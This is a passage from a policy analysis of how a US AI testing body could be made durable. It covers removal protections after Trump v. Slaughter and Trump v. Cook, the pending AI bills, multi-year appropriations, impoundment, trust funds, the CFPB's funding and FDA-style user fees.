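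An agency's age is misleading for a similar reason. Suppose half of a group of new agencies have a 75 percent chance of surviving each year and the other half have a 98 percent chance. About 13.5 percent of the group will close in the first year. After ten years, most of the fragile agencies have closed, and only about 3.5 percent of the survivors close in the next year. Old agencies would then look much safer than young ones even though no agency had become any safer. A founder who gets a testing body through its first decade may therefore have found out that it was already sturdy, without having made it any sturdier.

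### Delegating to a central banker

Central banks are the best-studied attempt to solve a commitment problem by giving a decision to someone else. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break that promise once people have agreed wages on that basis, because unexpected inflation raises employment for a while. People learn to expect this, so the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs.

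In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A small example with invented numbers shows why this might help. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected, both in percent. The government wants to minimize

L = ½π² − 4(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit from surprising people. Once expectations are fixed, an extra point of inflation adds harm of π and a benefit of 4, so the government chooses 4 percent. People foresee this and expect 4 percent, so there is no surprise and L is 8. A central banker who minds inflation four times as much would choose 1 percent. People would expect that too, and L, still measured by the government's own preferences, would fall to 0.5.

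Bennett McCallum, another economist, objected in 1995 that delegation only relocates the commitment problem. In the example, the government has replaced its promise about inflation with a promise to leave the banker alone, which may be no easier to believe. Once people expect 1 percent inflation, the government could override the banker and choose 4 percent, which would lower L to −4, a gain of 4.5. Unless the penalty for overriding the banker is at least that large, people will expect the government to do it, and inflation will return to 4 percent.

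Philip Keefer and David Stasavage (2003) studied when veto players make delegation work. Suppose the government in the example needs a legislature's consent to override the banker. If the legislature has the same preferences as the government, it will consent, and the extra veto player adds no protection. If the legislature instead gets a benefit of only 1 from each point of surprise inflation, it prefers a rate of 1 percent, so it has a reason to refuse and its veto protects the banker.

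A ministry tempted to misuse a company's test results could similarly hand them to a director who cares more than the ministry does about keeping companies' trust. Whether that reassured the company would depend on who could replace the director, and on whether those people were also tempted to misuse the results.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts recounts the early American history of the idea. Congress had printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency was almost worthless, so it gave the job of maintaining a sound currency to a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. In 1790 Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors for the First Bank of the United States as well, because even a suspicion of political manipulation would erode its credit.

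The First Bank's charter lapsed in 1811. The president could appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors of its successor, the Second Bank. Roberts writes that this independence was the bank's downfall. Andrew Jackson would not accept a national bank he couldn't control, so he vetoed an extension of the Second Bank's charter in 1832, and Congress didn't create another central bank for about 80 years.

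Jackson's veto counts against the second premise. Had he been able to choose the bank's directors, he might have redirected the bank and kept it. Insulating an institution from political control can make its opponents more likely to abolish it than redirect it, particularly when its legal authority expires on a set date and they only have to wait.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The third premise, that insulation is hard to reverse, looked fairly safe in the United States until recently. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair business practices. It gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld this removal protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, and dozens of other agencies have had similar protections.

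In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, so officials who use that power act on the president's behalf. He argued that voters can hold the president responsible for those officials only if the president can dismiss them. He found the same understanding in the First Congress's debates of 1789 and in a 1926 decision about a postmaster.

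The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts rejected that description. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. He wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties.

Slaughter also argued that Congress had relied on the old rule when it designed agencies. Roberts answered that this was "precisely the problem," because Congress had no right to rely on a power that belonged to the president. The three dissenters, led by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought ordinary people and regulated companies had relied on the rule too. The majority replied that the public had a more important interest in keeping the government accountable.

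This exchange may matter more than the constitutional history to anyone deciding whether to trust an insulated body. The protection had stood for more than a century, the last 91 years with the Court's approval, and others had built on it, but the Court still ended it. Officials also lost the protection in practice before the Court ruled. While it considered Slaughter's case, the Court suspended a lower court's order returning her to work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump had by then dismissed dozens of officials with similar protection, and members of at least eight agencies had sued.

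Congress never voted to remove the FTC's statutory protection. A count of veto players based on how laws are repealed would have missed the Court, which could end the protection by itself. Because the Court's ruling rests on the Constitution, Congress can't restore the protection with an ordinary law.

The FTC survives and keeps its powers for now. The Court has usually struck out an invalid removal rule and left the rest of the statute in place, though it didn't decide here whether to do so. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto any attempt to take such powers away, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to do it. The FTC may therefore be as safe from abolition as before, but a president can redirect it much more easily. A client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*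 (2026), predicts that agency policy may swing more from one president to the next.

### The Federal Reserve's exception

On the same day, the Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to let Lisa Cook remain a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, while her case continued. The president had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause."

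The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted Cook's protection from removal broadly. Judges can review a president's reasons for removing a governor. Those reasons must suggest that the governor is unfit for the job, and wanting a more agreeable replacement isn't enough. The governor must also receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it. A social media post demanding Cook's resignation provided neither. Courts can keep a governor in office during the dispute, a remedy that Slaughter didn't get. The justices did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and the president may try again to remove her after a proper hearing.

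Roberts justified the exception on historical grounds. In his view, the Federal Reserve continues the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation kept free of presidential control so that politics wouldn't influence monetary policy. He reasoned that the Fed can be more powerful than those banks as long as it follows the same principle.

An AI regulator would struggle to qualify for this exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the two rulings suggest that courts may look for a founding-era precedent for any other body that claims independence. AI testing has no obvious precedent. The closest founding-era parallel is probably the setting of weights and measures, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, but early American governments did not give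 that work to an independent institution.

Congress couldn't easily solve this by moving AI oversight into the Federal Reserve either. In a footnote, Roberts warned that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. The Federal Reserve might examine how banks use AI, but licensing new models would have little to do with setting interest rates.

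The reasons for the exception arguably apply to AI as well. Hamilton's worry about suspicion resembles a company's worry that officials will use test results for political ends, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence refers to economists' view that effective monetary policy requires commitment. But the majority relied more on history than on the value of commitment, and four justices declined to join it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, and Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why monetary policy alone should be exempt. If the Court took this criticism seriously, it could narrow the exception as easily as extend it.

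### What protection remains

A US body that only tests models and reports its findings has a better claim to independence than one that can punish companies. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open how far executive power extends and cited an earlier decision that had treated investigating and informing as help for Congress. The US center has no power over companies today. If Congress let the center block releases, it would do much the same work as the FTC, and the president would have to be able to remove its head. Congress can therefore give an AI body strong powers or try to make it independent, but probably not both.

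Less senior officials may also keep some protection. The Constitution lets a department's head appoint "inferior officers," who work under someone more senior. The Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the removal of some of these officers, and it did not say in June whether those decisions still stand. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks the ruling "opens the door" to arguments that the president can remove inferior officers and civil servants too.

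Before *Slaughter*, the Court had described the exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. An official who writes rules for the industry almost certainly wouldn't qualify. The head of testing at a center without regulatory powers might, though running a center could count as administration. An expert considering that job would be relying on the outcome of a lawsuit that nobody has yet brought.

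Congress can also control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring Senate approval of appointees, a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote that would need support from the minority party. It warns that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting.

That is a serious drawback for a testing body. These rules were designed for agencies that make mistakes by acting, such as by issuing a harsh regulation. Outsiders mostly fear that a testing body will stop working, and a rule that makes action harder doesn't prevent that. A quorum rule could even make the body easier to shut down, since a president who can fire members at will could fire enough of them to leave it without a quorum.

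Duties to act look more useful. Congress could require the center to test certain models, send the results to named committees, and publish a summary by a fixed date. The Court has never questioned Congress's general power to set procedures for agencies. A president could still appoint a director who did the minimum, but outsiders would at least see that the reports were late or thin. In 2026, they had to learn from the press that the US center had paused its reports.

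### The bills in Congress

| Bill | Location and leadership | Main powers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST, with a director whom the commerce secretary appoints | Voluntary testing only | Passed committee 29–0 in June 2026; not on the House floor by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, under a new under secretary in the July version | Licensed private verifiers, and emergency orders against a model | July version went to two House committees; a revised version followed by early December |
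| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | A license before any advanced model's release | Introduced in the Senate by early December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department, with a large role for the US center | Government testers inside companies, binding standards and power to block a release | Discussion draft in early December |

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with one Democrat and three other Republicans as cosponsors (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee then approved it with no votes against. It would authorize $20 million a year for the center (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But none of the 11 AI bills that passed House committees over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*,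 2026).

The House Science Committee's draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would place the center in NIST and let the commerce secretary appoint its director. It gives the director no removal protection. The center could sign voluntary agreements with developers and run classified and unclassified tests, but the bill denies it any power to make or enforce rules. It would lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it.

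Four of the changes to the US center in 2026 could still have happened under the draft bill. The department could have dropped Collin Burns within days. It would have had to appoint a first director within three months of the law's passage, but the bill sets no deadline for filling a later vacancy like the one that has lasted since July. Officials could have paused the public reports, because the bill leaves publication to the director. The bill also would not have stopped the president from giving similar work to the NSA.

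The draft would have helped the center in some smaller ways. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy. The center could keep working with foreign institutes, except those in adversary countries. The president could no longer abolish the center without Congress, though it needs that protection least at the moment.

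One clause might help companies more than the center's new legal status. Information that a developer gives the center could not become public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate a related activity of that developer. This is close to the narrow promise that would weaken the ratchet effect, in which companies share less because they fear tougher terms later. But it's unclear whether the clause also covers what testers discover themselves. If it doesn't, a company with a dangerous model would still have reason to worry about the center's findings.

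The other three bills, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would create something closer to a regulator. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and judge SAFE the strongest. Its testers would examine models before a company used them, even internally, and the center could limit how fast a company's models improved. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, private verification organizations would do the testing. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

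The three bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can fire. After *Slaughter*, their sponsors lose little by this, since the president would also control a separate commission with the same powers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for mandatory testing in an earlier proposal, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The choice of department affects which experts are nearby and which secretary is in charge, but the president would control the regulator in either one.

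The July version of FRONTIER addresses the problem of political control differently, by limiting when and for how long the commerce secretary could suspend a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a present or approaching danger of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

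These limits restrict how officials use a power but leave the president free to choose the officials. That makes them easier to reconcile with *Slaughter* than removal protection, and a judge can enforce them against any administration, hostile or friendly. The July version would also have made such orders the only way the federal government could restrict a model on these grounds. Anthropic would have welcomed that in June 2026, when it had 90 minutes to respond to the government. Officials could still have cited a different reason, however, such as Chinese access to the model.

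The bills have little time, because any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must start again. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the July version of FRONTIER went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. Of the three stronger bills, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, but a Democratic Congress would still need Trump's signature or the votes to override his veto.

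Supporters could try to include the center in a larger bill. The draft Great American AI Act includes text from an older bipartisan bill that would write the center into law and have the commerce secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This approach might help a popular measure pass despite a crowded legislative calendar, but it would also make the measure's passage depend on every other dispute in the package.

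### Bodies outside the president's control

Congress could set up a testing body that answers to Congress instead of the president. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions. The existing model is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. The president can't remove its head, the comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term. The July version of FRONTIER would have the comptroller general report each year on whether the private verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

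A congressional body could test models that companies offered it and publish the results, but it couldn't license or block models. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the comptroller general's role in the 1985 balanced-budget law, ruling that an official whom Congress can remove cannot carry out the law. A congressional body might also find it harder to work with the NSA, whose help matters for classified tests.

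It would not be free of politics either. Roberts warned that insulating agencies from the president often makes them more subservient to Congress. Congress can also lose interest, and in 1995 it stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for two decades. The president may also contest the arrangement, as Trump did when he tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court let her stay while she fought the dismissal but has not ruled on whether it was lawful.

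A corporation chartered by Congress could be more independent of both branches. *Slaughter* mentions the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as chartered bodies that need not have any government power. A chartered testing corporation could choose its own director and keep its staff when the presidency changed hands. But if Congress gave it power over companies, calling it a corporation probably wouldn't keep it outside the president's control.

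Shareholders chose the boards of the early national banks, but the developers that an AI testing corporation would test have the most obvious interest in owning it. Letting universities and professional societies choose the board would be safer, although they might struggle to persuade a developer to hand over an unreleased model. This design best suits developing test methods and training testers, which take many years but require little legal authority.

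State agencies can have real power without being under the president's control, because states can fine companies that do business in them and the president can't fire state officials. But governors can oppose new agencies too. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have created a Board of Frontier Models.

A state regulator would have less access than a federal one to intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, and would compete with the same companies for staff. Different rules in several states would also burden developers more than a single federal regulator would, which is a large part of the industry's case for a national law. States might still do well at enforcing duties that require little secret information, such as reporting incidents and publishing safety plans.

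Congress could end much of this state work with one statute. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, although state attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal duties. The revised version dropped the bar on stronger state laws, and neither MONITOR nor SAFE contains such a bar. A state agency founded now would be safe from the White House acting alone, but it would have to check each new federal AI bill for a clause removing its authority.

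## Multi-year budgets, fees and trust funds

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by cutting off its money, and the office has been unfunded since February 1996. The 1972 act that founded the office and listed its duties is still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies for members of Congress and produced about 750 reports and papers. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to a peak of $21.3 million in 1995. That year Congress was looking for ways to shrink the government and gave the office a final $3.6 million to shut down.

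Some of the people who closed OTA admired it. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, spoke of its "invaluable service" while arguing that other agencies did the same work. Earlier critics had accused OTA of finishing reports too late to be useful, and of political bias in a study of President Reagan's missile shield plan. Critics could easily make the same charge of duplication against the US center, since Trump gave the NSA similar work in June.

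OTA's statute is still in force, so Congress would only need to fund the agency and fill its two boards to revive it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final law included no money. Some of the work continued at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Congress had asked GAO to do more technology assessment, and in 2019 GAO planned to expand its team from 49 analysts to 140. But neither the statute nor jobs at another agency 25 years later helped a scientist who had joined OTA in 1994 expecting a career there.

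### Why annual money is easy to stop

The House, the Senate and the president are veto players who can each protect a US statute from repeal, but all three must also approve annual funding, so any one of them can block that funding.

Suppose passing a law requires the consent of three actors, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of turning against a testing body in a given year. There is a 0.8 percent chance that all three turn against it and repeal its statute, but a 49 percent chance that at least one does and could block its funding.

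Real budgets are much less fragile than this because Congress combines thousands of programs into a few large bills. To defund a program, an opponent has to hold up a whole bill or win an argument over one line in it. OTA lost an argument over its line, and small programs are most vulnerable to such arguments because few members will fight for them.

The US center's parent agency, NIST, gets its regular funding through the annual spending act for commerce, justice and science, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The instructions accompanying the 2026 act set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement but "up to" $10 million for the center, Federal Budget IQ reported. Because the $10 million is only a maximum, the Commerce Department could give the center less and still follow the instructions.

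The center also depends on NIST's overall budget. In May 2026 House appropriators proposed about $1 billion for NIST in fiscal 2027, a cut of $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). A month earlier, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), 26 organizations, including the software company Workday and several AI safety groups, had asked the appropriators for an increase.

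By the end of November, neither chamber of Congress had finished the annual spending bills. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that federal money was due to run out on 11 December and that a lapse would be the third of the year. Mike Rounds, a senator on the appropriations committee, expected another temporary measure lasting until February or March.

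A temporary funding measure usually lets agencies keep spending at last year's rate. The current one also bars them from starting new programs unless the measure itself makes an exception, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the FY2027 CR Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). So if Congress passed a law this month giving the center new duties, the center might have to wait for a full-year budget to begin them.

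### Permission and cash in the AI bills

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would authorize $100 million a year for the center for fiscal 2027 through 2029, ten times its present allocation. Testers wouldn't get the whole increase, because the center would also have to license private auditors and review developers' incident reports. Congress would have to appropriate the money in a separate act before the center received any of it.

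Obernolte also sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act and called its $20 million a year "insufficient". According to Roll Call, he offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million. Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million.

Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, said that the center should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed. But he didn't want the figure to "undermine future progress on the bill", according to his House Science Committee statement. He and the bill's sponsor both wanted a larger center, so they advanced a bill with a fifth of the money they had discussed. The bill only authorizes that amount and doesn't provide the money itself.

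An agency can also receive money without a current authorization. The Congressional Budget Office counted roughly half a trillion dollars of 2024 spending on programs whose authorizations had expired, and the US center has operated for three years without any authorization. A sum in an authorizing law still helps somewhat, because supporters can cite it when they ask for money and opponents find it harder to call the program improper. But a company estimating how many testers the center will have next year would learn more from the appropriations bill than from an authorizing law.

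Another weakness of the draft Great American AI Act is that its whole section on the center, including the funding and the power to collect fees, would expire three years after the law passed. In the survival model, three certain years of benefit are worth 2.85b today, far less than the 8b given up to join in the main example. Congress often renews expiring laws, but anyone giving up that much to join would be relying more on renewal than on the $300 million.

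### Money for more than one year

Congress can appropriate money beyond the current fiscal year in two ways. A multi-year appropriation gives an agency several years to spend money that is available now. An advance appropriation approves money now that the agency can start spending only in a later year.

Multi-year funding requires very little drafting. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026), a draft spending bill for 2027, would give the International Trade Administration $590 million and let it keep $102 million of that until September 2028. A similar clause could cover the US center.

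Suppose a team at the center begins a three-year project to develop a new test, and each year Congress has a 90 percent chance of renewing the team's funding. Under annual appropriations, the team needs two renewals, so it has an 81 percent chance of being funded to the end. A single three-year appropriation would raise this to 100 percent if nobody could take the money back. It would also let the team keep working during a government shutdown, because agencies can generally keep using unexpired money from earlier years.

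Congress can cancel multi-year funding before an agency spends it. In 2022 it gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about $80 billion to spend through 2031, mainly to improve tax enforcement. By March 2025 it had canceled more than half. Democrats accepted the first cuts in bargains over other spending, even though their party had created the fund. A large unspent balance is useful in such bargains because canceling it doesn't require immediate layoffs.

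Advance appropriations have a similar record. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to protect stations from political pressure. In July 2025 Congress canceled $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years, and the corporation announced within weeks that it would wind down. Special rules let the Senate pass the cancellation by a simple majority.

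Both kinds of money are still harder to stop than annual funding. The House, the Senate and the president had to act together to cancel them, whereas any one of the three can block next year's budget. This protection is weaker when one party controls all three, as Republicans did in July 2025.

British departments routinely plan several years ahead. The spending review of June 2025 set their day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and their investment budgets up to 2029–30. The UK institute's parent department can therefore plan with more confidence than NIST can, although its ministers can move money away from the institute. Parliament votes on spending every year, but a government with a majority can expect to win those votes. The greater risk to these budgets comes from the Treasury, which plans a new review every two years and can reopen them sooner if the government changes.

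In Britain, a spending promise is a much weaker commitment if it never enters a budget. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had announced them without setting aside the money. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in the same city, but researchers there had lost about ten months and had to plan again.

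The European Union sets spending ceilings for seven years at a time, currently to the end of 2027. All member states have to agree to them, and the European Parliament has to consent. The EU still passes a budget each year within those ceilings. If governments can't agree on the next seven-year framework, the last year's ceilings continue. If an annual budget is late, EU institutions can generally spend a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month.

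Existing work tends to continue during a budget deadlock in Brussels but can shut down during one in Washington. But the EU's multi-year spending ceilings cover broad categories, so they don't guarantee the AI Office any particular sum.

### Withholding money that Congress has voted

Presidents sometimes refuse to spend money that Congress has appropriated, a practice known as impoundment. After Richard Nixon did this on a large scale, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president who wants to cancel funding must now ask Congress, and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. If Congress doesn't approve the cancellation in that time, the president has to release the money.

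This procedure breaks down near the end of the fiscal year. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that was due to expire on 30 September, before the 45 days were over. This tactic, known as a pocket rescission, reverses the effect of congressional inaction, because the money expires if Congress does nothing. GAO considers it illegal, but the White House budget office disagrees.

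Aid organizations sued, and a federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order as it applied to about $4 billion, with three justices dissenting. The majority wrote that the government had shown enough at that early stage to suggest that the 1974 act barred this kind of lawsuit. The Court didn't decide whether pocket rescissions are legal, but the authority to spend the money expired four days later.

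Who can sue may matter more to a testing body than whether the tactic is legal. If private groups can't enforce the act, enforcement falls largely to the comptroller general, who heads GAO and had sued under the act only once by then, in 1975. A company whose tests stopped halfway, or a researcher who lost a fellowship, might have a good argument but be unable to get a court to hear it.

The threat of withholding makes every kind of appropriation less valuable. Suppose the team developing a new test also faces a 10 percent chance in each of the last two years that the president will withhold its money. Its chance of finishing falls from 100 to 81 percent with a three-year appropriation, and from 81 to about 66 percent with annual appropriations. The three-year appropriation is still clearly better, but it is now only as secure as annual appropriations were without the risk of withholding.

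Pocket rescissions also depend on an expiry date. Annual money is exposed every September, and three-year money mainly in the September of its final year. Money that stays available until the agency spends it has no expiry date, so the president would have to release it after 45 days. The draft Great American AI Act would make the center's appropriations available in this way, which could be more useful than the size of the authorization. Its three-year sunset would undo some of this protection by giving a hostile administration another date to wait for.

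An agency can more easily delay spending without attracting attention when the money has no deadline. It can keep hiring slowly or revising its plans, and nobody can point to a date by which it should have spent the money. Requiring quarterly reports on the center's spending and staff numbers would at least make the delay visible.

### Trust funds and endowments

A federal trust fund is an account that receives money from a particular source, such as a tax, for a particular purpose. It is less secure than its name suggests, because Congress can change the tax, the purpose or the amount released by passing another law. The person who sets up a private trust, by contrast, usually can't take the money back.

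Eric Patashnik's *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000) is about federal trust funds and the politics of commitment. Such a fund can support a commitment politically even though it is weak in law. People who pay a special tax may feel that they have bought something, and may punish politicians who spend the money elsewhere. This works best if the payers are also the beneficiaries and are organized well enough to notice a diversion.

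Drivers pay into the Highway Trust Fund through fuel taxes and use the roads it funds, while state governments and construction companies lobby for the spending. The federal gasoline tax has stayed at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, so the fund's income has fallen behind its costs. Since 2008, Congress has added about $275 billion, mostly from general revenue, rather than let road spending fall. The commitment to build roads has therefore outlasted the principle that drivers would pay for them.

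The Nuclear Waste Fund holds more than $40 billion but has delivered almost nothing. From 1983, electricity companies paid a tenth of a cent for each nuclear-generated kilowatt-hour, and in return the government promised to start taking away their used fuel by 1998. The government never opened a permanent site, largely because of political opposition in Nevada, and a court ended the fee in 2014.

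But the companies had signed contracts with the government, so they sued and have collected more than $10 billion in damages, paid from general revenue and not from the fund. The contracts didn't get the waste moved, but they protected the companies from bearing the whole cost of the government's failure. AI developers that give the US center access under a memorandum of understanding have no comparable protection.

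The difference between the two funds comes mostly from who gains and who loses when the money is spent, and has little to do with how Congress wrote the earmark. Road money benefits nearly every district, so almost every member of Congress has reason to spend it. A waste site benefits many districts slightly but provokes strong opposition in the district that would host it. An AI testing fund wouldn't face local opposition, but it would also have few natural defenders, because developers would pay for it and most of the benefit would go to people who will never know that a test prevented an attack.

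Fines are a riskier source of income. The federal Crime Victims Fund receives criminal fines and penalties, and Congress limits how much it pays out each year. The Senate Appropriations Committee would release $1.95 billion for 2027, but its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also expresses concern about the fund's health and directs the Justice Department to keep reminding prosecutors that the fund exists. A testing body funded by fines against AI companies would have an incentive to find violations, and it would lose income whenever the companies obeyed the law or the government stopped enforcing it.

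An endowment offers more independence because the body owns the capital and funds its work from the returns. In 1998 Britain created the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, now called Nesta, with £250 million from the national lottery. It became an independent charity in 2012, which reduced ministers' control over it without leaving it short of money.

A testing body that spent 4 percent of its endowment a year would need $250 million to match the US center's current $10 million a year, or $2.5 billion to spend $100 million a year. A government would have to provide 25 years of funding upfront, before it knew whether the body worked well. An endowment also offers little protection if a president can still appoint the people who spend it, so it suits a chartered corporation better than an office in the Commerce Department.

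### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress tried to fund the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) outside the annual budget when it created the bureau in 2010. The CFPB enforces consumer law against banks and lenders. It gets its money from the Federal Reserve, which has its own income. The bureau's director decides how much to request, up to a legal cap originally set at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

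The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve survived years of Republican hostility in Congress and a constitutional challenge from payday lenders, who argued that Congress had given up its control of public money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled against the lenders, seven to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only be a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may use it. Congress could therefore lawfully finance an AI body outside the annual appropriations process if it found a suitable source.

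Since a Supreme Court decision in 2020, the president had been able to dismiss the bureau's director at will. In February 2025, after the change of administration, White House budget director Russell Vought became the bureau's acting head. He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter and ordered staff to stop most of their work. In April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees, which led to a long court fight.

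Congress then reduced the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent in the tax and spending act of July 2025. It used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. An earlier version would have cut the cap to zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian found that the cut broke the procedure's rules.

In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, and that there had been none since 2022. A federal judge rejected this argument on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

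The bureau's funding arrangement served its designers' main purpose for about 14 years, a better record than most of the other devices have. The designers were worried about a hostile Congress, so they let the director decide how much money to request. That control became a weakness once a president could appoint a director who wanted the bureau to do less. Vought requested no money and for a time cut off new funding, which opponents in Congress had never managed to do by legislation.

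A law for an AI center could close part of this gap by fixing the amount, so that the center received the money each quarter whether or not its director asked for it. A director could still leave the money unspent, but the balance would grow and attract attention, and a successor could use it.

### Fees from the companies that need a decision

Fees work best when the payer badly wants the agency to do its job. In the 1980s drug companies often waited more than two years for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a new medicine. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge them for reviews, and the agency promised to meet deadlines in return. It hired more reviewers, and it now aims to decide on most new drugs within about ten months of accepting an application. In fiscal 2026 the fee for a full application was about $4.7 million.

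A drug company can't sell its product without FDA approval, so staff shortages at the agency delay the company's income. This gives companies a strong reason to support the agency's budget, even though they dislike many of its decisions. Congress has renewed the fees that companies pay the FDA every five years since 1992, under presidents of both parties. The current law runs until September 2027.

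The law also makes it harder for Congress to replace taxpayers' money with fees, because the FDA can collect and spend fees only if Congress keeps its regular funding above a minimum level. However, fees don't fully protect the agency from budget disputes. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the FDA could use fees it had already collected to keep reviewing applications, but it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee.

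The main objection to fees is that an agency may come to serve the companies that pay it. Drug companies negotiate review deadlines and other goals with the FDA before each renewal of the fee program, and the agency would have to dismiss many reviewers if Congress let the fees lapse. Critics worry that reviewers feel pressure to approve drugs as a deadline approaches. A company generally pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, which removes the most obvious incentive to approve it, but the agency still has an interest in keeping the industry as a whole satisfied.

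AI developers have less reason than drug companies to defend their regulator, because they can release models without the US center's approval. OpenAI's plan lets a release go ahead once the testers' deadline has passed, so a developer might even gain from an understaffed center. If late tests held up releases instead, developers would have a reason to lobby for more testers, but they would also lobby harder for easier tests.

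The draft Great American AI Act would let the center charge fees to large developers and the private auditors it licensed, up to the amount of its costs. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them without another vote in Congress. The $100 million authorization would need such a vote before it provided any money.

The center's fee income would be less secure than it looks. The director "may" set a fee but doesn't have to, and the commerce secretary would choose the director, so the center could lose this income the way the CFPB did. Because fees would be limited to actual costs, the center couldn't build a reserve for bad years. Unlike the FDA's, the fee clause also sets no minimum for regular funding, so appropriators could cut a dollar for every dollar the center collects in fees.

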